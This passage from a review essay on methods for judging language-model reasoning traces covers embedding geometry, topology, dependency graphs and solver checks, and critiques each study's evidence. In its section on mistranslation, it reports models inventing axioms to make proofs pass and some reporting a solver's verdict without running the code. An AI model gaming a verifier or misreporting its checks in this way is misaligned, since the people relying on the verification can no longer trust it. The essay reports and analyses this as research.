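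The bigger worry is that users care about the model's answer, not the answer selected by embedding geometry. A control addresses this by fixing the answer at the majority-vote winner and comparing its vote share with its margin in embedding distance. Across 18 combinations of benchmark, model and source of candidates, with another language model supplying the candidate answers, the margin had the higher AUROC by a median of 0.060. The two methods selected the same answer on 94% of questions anyway. The geometric score therefore carries information about the model's own answer, though the gain over counting votes is modest.

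Some of that information comes from vocabulary alone. In one test on MedQA, random codes replaced the content words, with a new set for each question, and AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.673 for Gemini and from 0.760 to 0.666 for Claude. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues treat the remaining signal as a lower bound on how much comes from structure. But within one question, a word presumably gets the same code in the trace as in the options, so a trace that names an option near its end would still end close to that option in embedding space. Skipping the last window removes only about the final 15 words, and many models will have named their answer before then.

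### Coverage, geometry and verbalization

A trace can't lead to the right answer if the right answer never comes up. For this reason, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues combined three scores:

- **Coverage:** a second language model proposes candidate answers in three separate draws, and a third model judges whether the right answer is among them.
- **Geometry:** this is the distance to the candidates, as before, plus how concentrated the votes are.
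- **Verbalization:** the model rereads its own trace and rates its confidence from 0 to 100.

With four traces per question, the combined score had a median AUROC of 0.78 over six combinations of benchmark and model, compared with 0.71 for the vote share over eight traces. It scored higher in all six, with a median gain of 0.075, and used about half as much compute as ten-trace voting. With a different embedding model, the median gain fell to 0.035.

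The judge compares the proposals with the known correct answer, so this version of coverage can't be computed at inference time, when nobody has the answer key. Coverage was also the strongest score on its own, with a median AUROC of 0.72 across the 18 combinations with generated candidates, compared with 0.66 for geometry and 0.61 for verbalization. All three together reached 0.78, but geometry and verbalization without coverage reached only 0.69. The comparison with voting therefore overstates what a user could achieve, and the fixed-answer control is better evidence for geometry.

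Coverage doesn't use the trace and mostly measures how hard the question is. Every question gets a single score, so none of the AUROCs in this work is within-problem. After adjustment for difficulty, estimated from the other models' results, the combined score had an AUROC between 0.50, which is chance level, and 0.72.

Geometry does have one clear advantage over voting, which appears on questions where none of the sampled traces reaches the right answer. The traces may all agree on a wrong one. Vote share barely separated these questions from correctly answered ones (AUROC 0.48 to 0.61 across six combinations), while the geometric score separated them better (0.61 to 0.88). However, the geometric score still assigned more confidence to these cases than to wrong answers where at least one trace had reached the right one.

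### The path without the options

One feature in the table above is a simple attempt to judge the reasoning from its path alone, without candidate answers. It is the average distance between neighbouring windows, with larger jumps taken as a bad sign. Its AUROC was between 0.490 and 0.593, so it was close to useless for predicting geometry's pick.

Peng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GLOBE*, use the path for a different purpose, which is to decide when a model should stop reasoning. They embed each segment of the trace as the model writes it and scale every embedding to length 1. Then they compute

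net-displacement ratio = distance from the first point to the latest / total length of the path

The method divides the distance between the start and end of the reasoning path in embedding space by the path's total length. If four moves of 0.8 each end 0.4 from the start, the ratio is 0.4/3.2 = 0.125. The method also counts reversals, which are moves that go partly back along the previous move. Many reversals and a low ratio suggest that the model is repeating earlier reasoning, so the software ends the reasoning and asks for an answer. Earlier in the trace, a separate rule stops the model if a trial answer has high token confidence. Across two models and five benchmarks, the two rules together cut output tokens by 49.7%, and the average score was 80.6%, compared with 80.0% for full traces.

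Peng and colleagues did not use the path to score answers, and it isn't clear how much the path measures beyond length. Two points at distance 1 from the origin can't be more than 2 apart, while the path keeps growing, so any sufficiently long trace will have a low ratio. In the extreme case where all segments are equally similar to each other, their formula counts every change of direction as a reversal and the ratio is 1 divided by the number of moves, so the rule would only limit length.

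### Persistent homology with five points

Another approach uses the shape of the whole set of points instead of the path. The usual tool is persistent homology, which tracks how groups and holes in the set appear and disappear as the scale gets coarser.

Imagine that a trace has four steps and that their embeddings lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the procedure is the same.) Choose a distance threshold. Draw a line between any two points that are no further apart than the threshold, and fill in a triangle whenever all three of its sides are there. The result is a Vietoris–Rips complex. Now raise the threshold from zero:

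| Threshold | What happens | Connected components | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No lines yet | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | The four sides appear | 1 | 1 |
| 1.41 | The diagonals appear and the triangles fill the square | 1 | 0 |

A connected component is a group of points linked by lines. Every component is born at threshold 0, and one dies each time two merge. With four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, three components die at threshold 1 and the last survives. A loop is a ring of lines around a gap that no triangles fill. The square's loop is born at 1 and dies at 1.41, so its lifetime is 0.41. Long lifetimes usually count as real structure and short ones as noise.

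If a fifth step lies at the centre of the square, 0.71 from each corner, all five points join into one component at that distance. When the sides appear at 1, each immediately forms a filled triangle with the centre, so there is never a loop. This can be read as the first four steps circling a topic and the fifth connecting them.

The calculation ignores the order of the steps, and the points form a square only because the embedding model put them there. A different embedding model or a different way of dividing the trace into steps could remove the loop without changing the logic. The number of components at threshold 0 equals the number of steps, so the standard list of topological features includes a measure of length.

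### Similarity to expert solutions

In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this to traces from eight open-weight models on 180 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They judged the quality of a trace by its similarity to solutions written by experts, and did not try to predict whether its answer was right. An algorithm built to align biological sequences such as DNA matches steps in the trace with steps in the expert solution, in order, and can skip steps for a penalty. The quality score is the average similarity of the matched steps.

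They then fitted a linear regression for each model and measured R², the share of the variation in quality that the features explain. Topological features had a mean R² of 0.236, compared with 0.064 for ordinary graph measures, such as whether the trace returns to an earlier cluster of steps and how far apart the clusters are. However, the regressions used about 25 usable topological features but only six graph measures, and they were tested on the same traces they were fitted to. With 180 traces, 25 random features would reach an R² of about 0.14 on average. Adjusted R², which corrects for the number of features, was only 0.112 for topology and 0.032 for graph measures, though topology's was still higher for seven of the eight models.

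The result applies to individual traces, but it doesn't show whether their answers are correct. A trace that follows the expert solution and then contains an arithmetic error would score well, while a correct solution that takes an unusual route could score badly. The topological features and the quality score are also computed from the same embeddings, so quirks of the embedding model may explain part of the relationship between them. Tan and colleagues caution against treating loops as literal detours in the argument.

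### Loops of words

Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026), in *Reasoning is topologically simple*, avoid embeddings altogether. Their points are words, and their threshold is the position in the text. Each new sentence links all of its words to each other and fills in the space between them, after a filter removes very common words. Take these four sentences:

1. The farmer sells eggs.
2. Some eggs go into baking.
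3. Baking reduces what the farmer sells.
4. The farmer sells the eggs that baking leaves.

The first three sentences link "sells" with "eggs", "eggs" with "baking", and "baking" with "sells". Sentence 3 creates a loop because every pair has now appeared together, but all three words have not. Sentence 4 uses all three, which ends the loop after one sentence. The loop would have lasted longer if the writer had taken longer to bring the ideas together.

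The final measure is the total lifetime of all loops divided by the average total for 200 shuffled versions of the text. Values below 1 mean the text has fewer or shorter-lived loops than its shuffled versions. Kapulkin and Kershaw hypothesize that better reasoning has lower values because it combines ideas soon after introducing them.

They computed the measure for 48 open-weight models on 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, using the first 100 sentences of each trace. Then they compared each model's median with its rating on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The rank correlation was −0.444, so more capable models tended to have simpler traces. In 69% of pairs of models from the same lab, the stronger model had simpler traces.

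This result is about whole models, and the experiment doesn't test whether a model's correct traces are simpler than its wrong ones. Capable models might write more simply for reasons of style. Kapulkin and Kershaw describe the relationship as a statistical tendency, not a way to judge an individual text. Another of their experiments supports this caution, since it shows that a proof can solve an open problem and still have a complicated pattern of words. They compared 135 of the AI-written papers in which OpenAI presented solutions to open mathematical problems with human papers from the same fields, and the human paper was simpler in 126 pairs.

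### Loops as a good sign

Work on the correctness of answers to individual questions suggests the opposite. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Global Hypothesis Space for Enhancing Synergistic Reasoning Chain*, sampled several traces per question and merged them into one graph, representing equivalent steps as a single point. With DeepSeek-V3, longer-lived loops were associated with correct answers. Loop lifetime alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.726, ranging from 0.641 on GSM8K to 0.791 on a general-knowledge benchmark.

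The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different kinds of loops. In a merged graph, a loop can form when two traces take different routes to the same fact. Zhang and colleagues regard this as cross-checking, so loop lifetime would partly measure agreement between traces. Their distances also include the model's confidence in each step, so the signal doesn't come from shape alone.

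The relationship between loops and accuracy can change direction even within one study. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with an ordinary chain of steps, a tree of alternatives, and a graph in which branches can merge. On GSM8K, these methods averaged 0.08, 0.27 and 0.70 loops, with accuracies of 67%, 75.5% and 79%. The more elaborate methods also explore more, which may account for some of the difference in accuracy. Across everything the model explored, more loops went with higher accuracy, but on the final path to the answer, more loops went with lower accuracy. For the full exploration, the number of loops predicted accuracy less well than the number of tokens or the running time.

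## Graphs of how reasoning steps depend on one another

A dependency graph represents each reasoning step as a node, with an edge to each later step that uses it. The graph records reliance directly, whereas two steps can be close together in embedding space without either relying on the other. A language model usually has to infer the edges from the trace, so *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats such a graph as a description of the output, not of the model's hidden reasoning.

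### Eight steps and nine edges

Here is an attempt at the egg problem that goes down a dead end and comes back:

1. I need the number of eggs left over, then I multiply by $2.
2. After breakfast, 16 − 3 = 13 eggs are left.
3. Suppose the baking uses no more eggs.
4. Then the farmer makes 13 × 2 = 26.
5. Wait, that ignores the baking.
6. So back to the 13 eggs left after breakfast.
7. Baking takes 4, so 13 − 4 = 9.
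8. 9 × 2 = 18. The answer is $18.

A program can make these cuts by looking for words such as "wait", "so" and "then". The next job is to label the dependencies. One reasonable list of edges is:

- 1 → 2: the plan calls for the number of eggs left over.
- 2 → 3: the assumption is about the 13 eggs.
- 2 → 4 and 3 → 4: the calculation uses both the 13 and the assumption.
- 4 → 5: step 5 checks step 4.
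- 5 → 6: the failed check sends the model back.
- 2 → 6: the two steps say the same thing.
- 6 → 7: the subtraction starts from the 13.
- 7 → 8: the final calculation uses the 9.

Some methods then merge repeated steps. Steps 2 and 6 become a single node, which leaves seven nodes and eight edges. The edge from 5 to 6 now points to the merged node, so the graph contains a loop (2/6 → 4 → 5 → 2/6) that shows the reasoning returning to an earlier step.

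Another reader might add an edge from 1 to 8, because the plan mentions multiplying by $2. Language models also differ in the graphs they build. In *Beyond Context Length* (2026), a Gemini model and a GPT model built reasoning graphs for the same 6,550 cases. The two graphs had the same depth in 65.6% of cases and the same width (the largest number of steps on one level) in 59.6%.

### The failed-step fraction

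The simplest score from such a graph is the share of steps that belong to abandoned attempts. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, call it the failed-step fraction:

failed-step fraction = failed nodes / all nodes

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, labels the steps. Given a single prompt, it turns the trace into code for a diagram with successful steps in blue and failed attempts in pink. In the trace above, steps 3 and 4 form the dead end, so the fraction is 2/8 = 0.25. If Claude also coloured step 5 pink, the fraction would be 3/8, or about 0.38.

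"Failed" here means that the model abandoned the attempt, whether or not the step is wrong. Trace A, which is correct, and trace B, which leaves out the baking and answers $26, have no abandoned steps, so both have a fraction of 0. The eight-step trace is also correct, but ranking traces from lowest fraction to highest would put it below trace B.

Feng and colleagues tested the score on ten reasoning models, using 300 competition mathematics problems from HARP and the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Each model answered each question 16 times. For each question, they subtracted the average fraction from each trace's fraction, did the same for correctness, and correlated the differences. This removes the effect of question difficulty, as within-problem AUROC does. A lower fraction was associated with higher accuracy for all ten models on both datasets.

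They ran the same test on length and on review, which they define as the share of a trace's characters used to check, restate or undo earlier work. Llama 4 Maverick labelled the review passages and agreed with human labels about 90% of the time. For most models, shorter traces and traces with less review were more often right, especially on harder mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on mathematics, where more review was associated with higher accuracy. Results were mixed on easier problems.

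Most models produced their 16 traces at four different temperatures, which could affect both accuracy and the number of dead ends. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Claude ran at a single temperature and showed the same relationship. Length is harder to rule out, because Feng and colleagues tested each measure separately, so their correlations don't show how much the failed-step fraction adds once length is known.

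Other work links backtracking to errors. In *AbductionBench* (2026), wrong traces from eight models had more backtracking and branching around the midpoint than correct ones. In *TRACES* (2026), wrong traces on mathematics problems looped more often between types of step. *AbductionBench* compares traces across the questions in a dataset, so question difficulty may explain part of its result.

### Choosing traces and cutting out dead ends

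To test the score, Feng and colleagues sampled 64 traces per problem and picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random pick. It also helped every model on GPQA Diamond, and generally did better than picking the shortest trace or the one with the least review. Claude was the weakest of the tested models on the AIME problems, so its ability to answer them is unlikely to explain the gains.

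The comparison left out majority voting, the obvious way to choose among 64 answers. Choosing by any score that correlates with correctness will raise accuracy, so the selection test doesn't show that dead ends cause errors, although Feng and colleagues describe it as causal evidence.

Their editing experiment is better suited to that question. They took 240 traces with wrong answers, located a failed branch in each, and had the model continue eight times from three starting points. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer.

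| Model and branch | Failed branch kept | Failed branch removed | Replaced by a short summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the failed branch added 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt biases what the model later writes, even after it backtracks. That may be right, but all of these traces had gone wrong, so keeping less of them should help in any case. The experiment had no control that removed an equally long stretch of successful steps.

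### Leaving a branch that could have worked

The failed-step fraction treats all abandoned attempts alike, even though abandoning a hopeless line of reasoning is a good decision. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish hopeless branches from those that could still reach a solution, using puzzles where a program can check this. They studied Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on logic grids, planning problems and the 24 Game, where the goal is to write an expression that makes 24 from four numbers.

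Words such as "alternatively" often mark a change of approach. About half of the steps with such words left a branch that was already dead. Leaving a branch that could still have worked mainly wasted tokens, since the model usually reached the answer later. When this happened, the odds of a wrong answer were only 1.07 times as high as in other traces of the same length on the same task. When a trace contained a step that its earlier results didn't permit, the odds were 2.90 times as high.

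This suggests that a high failed-step fraction is partly a symptom of other errors, though it doesn't refute Feng and colleagues, who counted all the steps in failed branches across ten models. Li and colleagues' counts of each kind of failure also predicted wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.95 after adjusting for length, compared with 0.84 from knowing only which task a trace came from. But their method doesn't carry over to ordinary questions, because their program relies on having the puzzle's rules and being able to compute its solutions.

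### LCoT2Tree

In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on the whole structure instead of using a single fraction, which discards most of the graph. Their tool, LCoT2Tree, uses DeepSeek-V3 to summarize the trace as a numbered list of main steps. A program cuts the trace at words like "wait", and DeepSeek-V3 matches each piece to the list and labels it as continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying. The pieces form a tree, in which returning to an earlier step starts a new branch.

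The classifier predicts whether the final answer is right. Jiang and colleagues tested it on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy for the five models was between 71% and 77%, 3.9 to 8.3 points better than a classifier given only the trace's length. The gain was largest on MMLU-Pro and almost nil on programming problems, where the length-only classifier already reached 76% to 85%. Wrong traces often branched too much or too little.

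Jiang and colleagues also compared their classifier with voting. On hard mathematics problems, with ten traces each from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, picking the trace with the highest-scoring tree gave the right answer 66.0% of the time, compared with 80.4% for plain majority voting and 82.5% for voting weighted by the tree scores. For a second model, QwQ-32B, weighted and plain voting tied at 71.2%. Selecting a trace by its structure was therefore much less accurate than voting, and using structure to weight the votes helped little.

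### CoT2Graph

In a tree, each step has only one parent, so step 4 of the egg trace couldn't depend on both step 2 and step 3. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, use a full graph instead. Their method, CoT2Graph, cuts traces at cue words and joins any fragment under 100 characters to the next one. Then Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, labels every pair of steps with one of five edge types or "none".

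| Type of edge from A to B | Meaning | Egg trace |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | B follows directly from A | 7 → 8 |
| Background | A supplies knowledge or an assumption that B uses | 3 → 4 |
| Observation | B comments on A or relates to it more loosely | 5 → 6 |
| Meta-reflection | B plans or checks the reasoning | 4 → 5 |
| Repetition | A and B say the same thing | 2 → 6 |

Llama also rates the strength of each edge from 0 to 10. A score of 5 means step A contributes to step B but isn't essential, and a 9 or 10 means B follows from A alone. Steps joined by repetition edges merge into one node. If merging leaves two edges between the same pair of nodes, only the stronger one is kept.

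To check Llama's labels, two people and a Claude model labelled 95 pairs of steps from three traces. Llama's labels matched their majority vote on 85.3% of the pairs. The sample included only one pair that Llama had labelled a repetition, so it barely tests the merging. Llama labelled 19 of the pairs "none", but the majority labelled three of those as linked. If most pairs in a long trace are unrelated, errors at that rate could leave many edges out of the graph.

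The classifier is a graph neural network, which passes information along the edges. Its input does not include the text. Each node starts with six numbers: its position, its position divided by the number of nodes *n*, its number of incoming edges divided by *n*, its number of outgoing edges divided by *n*, incoming minus outgoing edges, and incoming edges divided by one more than the number of outgoing edges. After merging, step 4 of the egg trace is the fourth of seven nodes, with two edges in and one out, so it starts as (4, 0.57, 0.29, 0.14, 1, 1).

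The network then updates every node:

new state of *i* = σ( Σ α(j→i) × W × state of *j* )

The sum covers node *i* and every node *j* with an edge into *i*. W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The attention weights α sum to 1 and depend on the two nodes and on the type and strength of the edge. After two rounds, the network averages all the nodes and turns the average into a probability that the answer is right.

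### How good are the predictions?

Banfi and colleagues tested three open-weight models on GPQA. Their logistic-regression baseline uses only the length of the trace. The first three numeric columns show accuracy.

| Model | Length only | LCoT2Tree | CoT2Graph | CoT2Graph, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% | 58.2% |
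| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% | 51.5% |

CoT2Graph is the most accurate each time, beating length by 3.4 to 7.8 points. But Banfi and colleagues don't report the share of correct answers in each set, and accuracy means little without it. If MiMo were right 65% of the time, a rule that always predicted "correct" would match CoT2Graph's 64.8%.

Macro F1 is a partial substitute. For each class, F1 combines the share of its members that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are correct. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for right answers and wrong answers. Always predicting the same outcome scores below 50%, and random guessing averages at most 50%. By this measure, the graph carries some information about whether the two DeepSeek models' answers are right, and hardly any about whether MiMo's are.

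The edges may contribute less to accuracy than the headline result suggests. For the 7B DeepSeek model, a network that received the same node and edge features but passed no information along the edges reached 68.4%, only 2.1 points lower. Hiding the inference label cut accuracy to 63.0%, but hiding *all* the edge types cut it only to 66.1%. Removing more information shouldn't reduce accuracy less, and each test set had only 100 traces, so some of these differences are probably noise.

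### Early plans and overloaded steps

Banfi and colleagues then looked for the nodes that most influenced the network, using a tool that finds a small set of nodes sufficient to preserve its prediction. In traces that the network rightly predicted to be correct, the influential nodes were mostly in the first 20–25% of steps. On inspection, these steps mainly set up the problem and divided it into parts, like step 1 of the egg trace. In traces that it rightly predicted to be wrong, influence shifted towards the middle, to steps with many incoming edges where the language model tried to combine several lines of reasoning.

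A step with many premises plausibly has more ways to fail. But as Banfi and colleagues point out, these results explain the network's predictions, not the language model's errors. Wrong traces also tend to be longer, so their middle steps have more preceding material to connect to.

Correct answers can come from reasoning with different structures. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) shows two correct traces by the same model on the same puzzle that score 0.059 and 0.362 on the paper's measure of how focused the reasoning is.

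### Errors inside a step

Suppose step 7 of the egg trace contained the error 13 − 4 = 8, and step 8 then gave $16. Every edge in the graph would stay the same, so a classifier that uses only the graph would have to give the wrong trace the same score as the right one.

Banfi and colleagues measured this blind spot by training a similar network to classify individual steps, with labels from GPT-5 Mini. It correctly identified 66.5% of redundant steps and 65.2% of relevant ones. On the task of finding hallucinated steps, meaning steps with a false or unsupported claim, it identified only 7.9%. Redundancy is a relationship between steps, so it shows up in the graph, while most hallucinations lie within a single step. The 7.9% may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a network trained mostly on correct steps can do well by rarely predicting anything else. But the graph can't replace checking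 each step's content.

Hallucination was weakly linked to the order of steps, with hallucinated steps about seven percentage points more likely than correct ones to appear before something they depended on.

### Picking one of five traces

CoT2Graph does better at choosing among attempts at the same question, where difficulty can't help. With five traces per question from the 7B DeepSeek model on MMLU-Pro, a random pick was right 43.2% of the time, CoT2Graph's pick was right 54.5% of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached 68.3%. A reward model trained to judge the text of a response reached 50.8%, or about 51.6% when combined with token entropy (how spread out the DeepSeek model's next-token probabilities are). Adding token entropy to CoT2Graph raised its accuracy to 56.1%.

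The comparison again omits majority voting. The margins are also small. Banfi and colleagues held out 30% of the 600 questions for testing, and if the figures come from those 180 questions, the 2.9-point lead amounts to about five questions. CoT2Graph's ranking also correlates moderately (above 0.4) with a ranking by length, so part of the gain probably comes from length.

### What the labelling costs

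Checking every pair of steps gets expensive quickly. A trace with *n* steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs in which one step comes before the other:

- 8 steps: 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs
- 40 steps: 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs
- 62 steps: 62 × 61 / 2 = 1,891 pairs

The 7B model's GPQA traces averaged 62 steps, and labelling each trace took 2.28 minutes on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Labelling five traces for one question would take over 11 minutes. Banfi and colleagues estimate 0.12 minutes per trace on an H100, a data-centre chip, but they recommend the method mainly for analysing traces after the fact.

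Asking for the whole graph at once, as Feng and colleagues do, takes fewer prompts. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) also uses a single prompt to list each step's direct dependencies, with a confidence for each one. The labelling model can be small. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter model to mark failed steps, using almost the same prompt that Feng and colleagues gave Claude.

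### Using a detector on another model

A classifier that has learned general signs of bad reasoning should also work on models it wasn't trained on. Banfi and colleagues trained CoT2Graph on GPQA traces from each model and tested it on all three. The table shows macro F1.

| Trained on | Tested on DeepSeek 7B | Tested on DeepSeek 14B | Tested on MiMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.0% | 56.6% | 50.0% |
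| DeepSeek 14B | 57.3% | 58.2% | 45.8% |
| MiMo | 60.7% | 54.1% | 51.5% |

The detector trained on MiMo scored 60.7% on the 7B DeepSeek model, while the detector trained on that DeepSeek model scored only 50.0% on MiMo. Banfi and colleagues suggest that MiMo's training by reinforcement learning gives it more varied reasoning, which teaches a detector more general patterns. (The two DeepSeek models learned by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1.)

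The columns suggest a simpler explanation. Every detector did worst on MiMo, including the one trained on MiMo. Averaged over the three tests, the detectors differ by less than three points, while the three tested models differ by about eleven. Switching models therefore reduces performance only slightly, but mostly because performance was already low, with even MiMo's own detector barely better than guessing.

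## Checking whether each step follows from its premises

A score based on the pattern of steps compares a trace with other traces, for example by how many dead ends it has. Testing an inference means asking whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Here is a trace with a perfectly normal pattern:

1. Every hen that lays daily is brown.
2. Hetty is brown.
3. So Hetty lays daily.

Suppose a trace says that (1) every hen that lays daily is brown, (2) Hetty is brown, and (3) therefore Hetty lays daily. Step 3 relies on steps 1 and 2, and the trace has no hedging or backtracking. But step 3 doesn't follow, because step 1 allows for brown hens that don't lay daily. If steps 2 and 3 were swapped, the argument would be valid, but its dependency graph would look the same. This helps explain why CoT2Graph missed most hallucinated steps.

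### How a solver tests an inference

A solver is a program that looks for a way to make a set of logical statements all true at once. It needs the statements in a formal language such as first-order logic, which has symbols for "for all" (∀), "there exists" (∃), "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). The premises about Hetty become:

∀x. LaysDaily(x) → Brown(x)

Brown(hetty)

To test the conclusion, the solver adds its negation, ¬LaysDaily(hetty), to the premises. The conclusion would follow if the three statements could not all be true together. They can, since Hetty may be a brown hen that lays once a week, so step 3 fails.

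*Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to use a solver in this way, also requires the premises to be consistent. Otherwise, contradictory premises would "prove" any conclusion, because they stay contradictory whatever the solver adds to them.

### VeriCoT on a three-step trace

Real traces rarely state all their premises, so a checker has to find the missing ones. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate each step into logic and look for those premises, and a solver called Z3 to test the result. In a shortened version of the paper's example, a document says that a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023.

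**Step 1: "Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob."** The translation is

birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie)

No premises have been established yet, so this step doesn't follow from anything. The language model finds the same facts in the question and adds them as a premise, so the step passes.

**Step 2: "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023."** The vocabulary so far has no word for age, so the model adds one and writes

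age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18

The solver doesn't know how birth years relate to ages. The model supplies a premise from common knowledge, that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year:

∀x, y. age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now passes.

**Step 3: "So Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023."** This becomes Qualifies(charlie). The missing premise is the rule in the document:

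∀x. (age(x, 2023) < 21 ∧ ∃y. (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x)

Steps 1 and 2 satisfy both conditions. Adding ¬Qualifies(charlie) produces a contradiction, so the step passes, and so does the trace.

A step can fail in three ways. It is *untranslatable* if the model can't express it in the logic VeriCoT supports, *contradictory* if it conflicts with what is already established, and *ungrounded* if the model can't find premises that would make it follow.

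Whether a step is contradictory or ungrounded depends on which premises the model supplies. Feng, Weir and colleagues say that if step 2 had read "at most 15", VeriCoT would report a contradiction. By their own definitions, the step should be ungrounded, because the premise only sets an upper limit of 18 and an age of 12 would satisfy both statements. A contradiction would require another premise, such as that a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year minus one, which makes Charlie at least 17.

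*LogicTrack* (2026) applies a similar check while the model is still writing, so that only verified conclusions can serve as premises for later steps.

### How well a pass predicts a correct answer

The main test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three benchmarks. ProofWriter has small sets of facts and rules in plain English, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA, part of LegalBench, has questions on tax law. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

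| Benchmark | Accuracy, all traces | Traces that passed | Accuracy if passed | Accuracy if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| LegalBench (SARA) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Whether a reasoning trace passes VeriCoT's check helps predict whether its answer is correct on ProofWriter, where the text already reads like logic, but barely helps on BioASQ or SARA. Scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.72 on ProofWriter, 0.52 on BioASQ and 0.53 on SARA. Feng, Weir and colleagues call VeriCoT a strong predictor of correctness, but this fits only the ProofWriter result. A failed trace often has a correct answer, partly because one unsupported remark is enough to fail it.

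A trace can pass only if every step translates, so at least 45% of ProofWriter traces, 25% of BioASQ traces and 15% of SARA traces translated in full. The true shares are presumably higher, because ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure. Still, some sentences are hard to translate. One trace about a tax statute failed because it said there "might be jurisdictional implications", and the logic cannot express possibility. Such hedges, which are informative in word-counting methods, are a problem for translation.

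Nearly all the passes depend on premises that a language model supplied. Without the search for premises, pass rates fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. A judge model rated 84% to 93% of the common-knowledge premises acceptable, so some passes probably rest on false ones.

When Feng, Weir and colleagues showed Claude its errors and let it revise, the pass rate on ProofWriter rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but answer accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. Accuracy rose slightly on the other two benchmarks. The feedback mostly made the traces easier to verify.

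### When the translation is wrong

The solver tests the translation, which may not match the text. Suppose the model reverses step 1 of the Hetty trace when translating it and writes "every brown hen lays daily". Step 3 then follows, and an invalid trace passes. *FaithformBench* (2026) points out that a faithful translator must preserve the errors in invalid reasoning.

VeriCoT's own published examples include a subtler case. A ProofWriter trace ends by stating that the mouse visits the rabbit, because the mouse is big and big things visit the rabbit. The translation reads: *if* the mouse is big and every big animal visits the rabbit, *then* the mouse visits the rabbit. This is true of any mouse in any story, so it would pass with no premises at all. The solver never checked whether the mouse visits the rabbit. (It does, so no harm came of it in this case.)

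Stronger models don't necessarily solve the problem. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) found that GPT-5 invented axioms while proving conclusions, which can be revealed by comparing the translation with the proof. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises, and a judge model didn't detect the errors. In legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026) also found invented axioms, such as assumptions about harm that weren't in the source text. Some models reported a solver's verdict without running the code.

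One safeguard, described in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), is to translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, and then test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. On two Texas legal codes, rules that failed this test had 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. But if the first translation reverses the rule about hens and the next two are accurate, both logical versions will contain the same reversed rule and will pass the test.

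### VeryTrace: a program where possible, a model elsewhere

VeriCoT requires every step to fit into logic. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, use a looser format that treats a trace as a series of changes to a *state*, which is a list of variables and their current values. Each step also makes a claim and names the facts or earlier claims it relies on. There are four types of step:

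- **Compute** changes a variable through a formula, such as eggs = 13 − 4. A program recalculates it, so it would catch a trace that says 8.
- **Assume** brings in something from the problem. A language model checks that it fits.
- **Deduce** draws a conclusion by a named rule, such as "if A then B; A; so B". A language model judges whether it follows.
- **Conclude** gives the answer, and a language model judges whether it follows from the earlier claims.

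A program also checks that no step relies on a later one, and tests any constraints it can evaluate, such as a robot staying off a forbidden square. A separate call to the model lists the facts and constraints before it receives the trace, to stop the translator from leaving out facts that would expose an error. If a check fails, the original model gets a report of where and why, and tries again, for up to five rounds.

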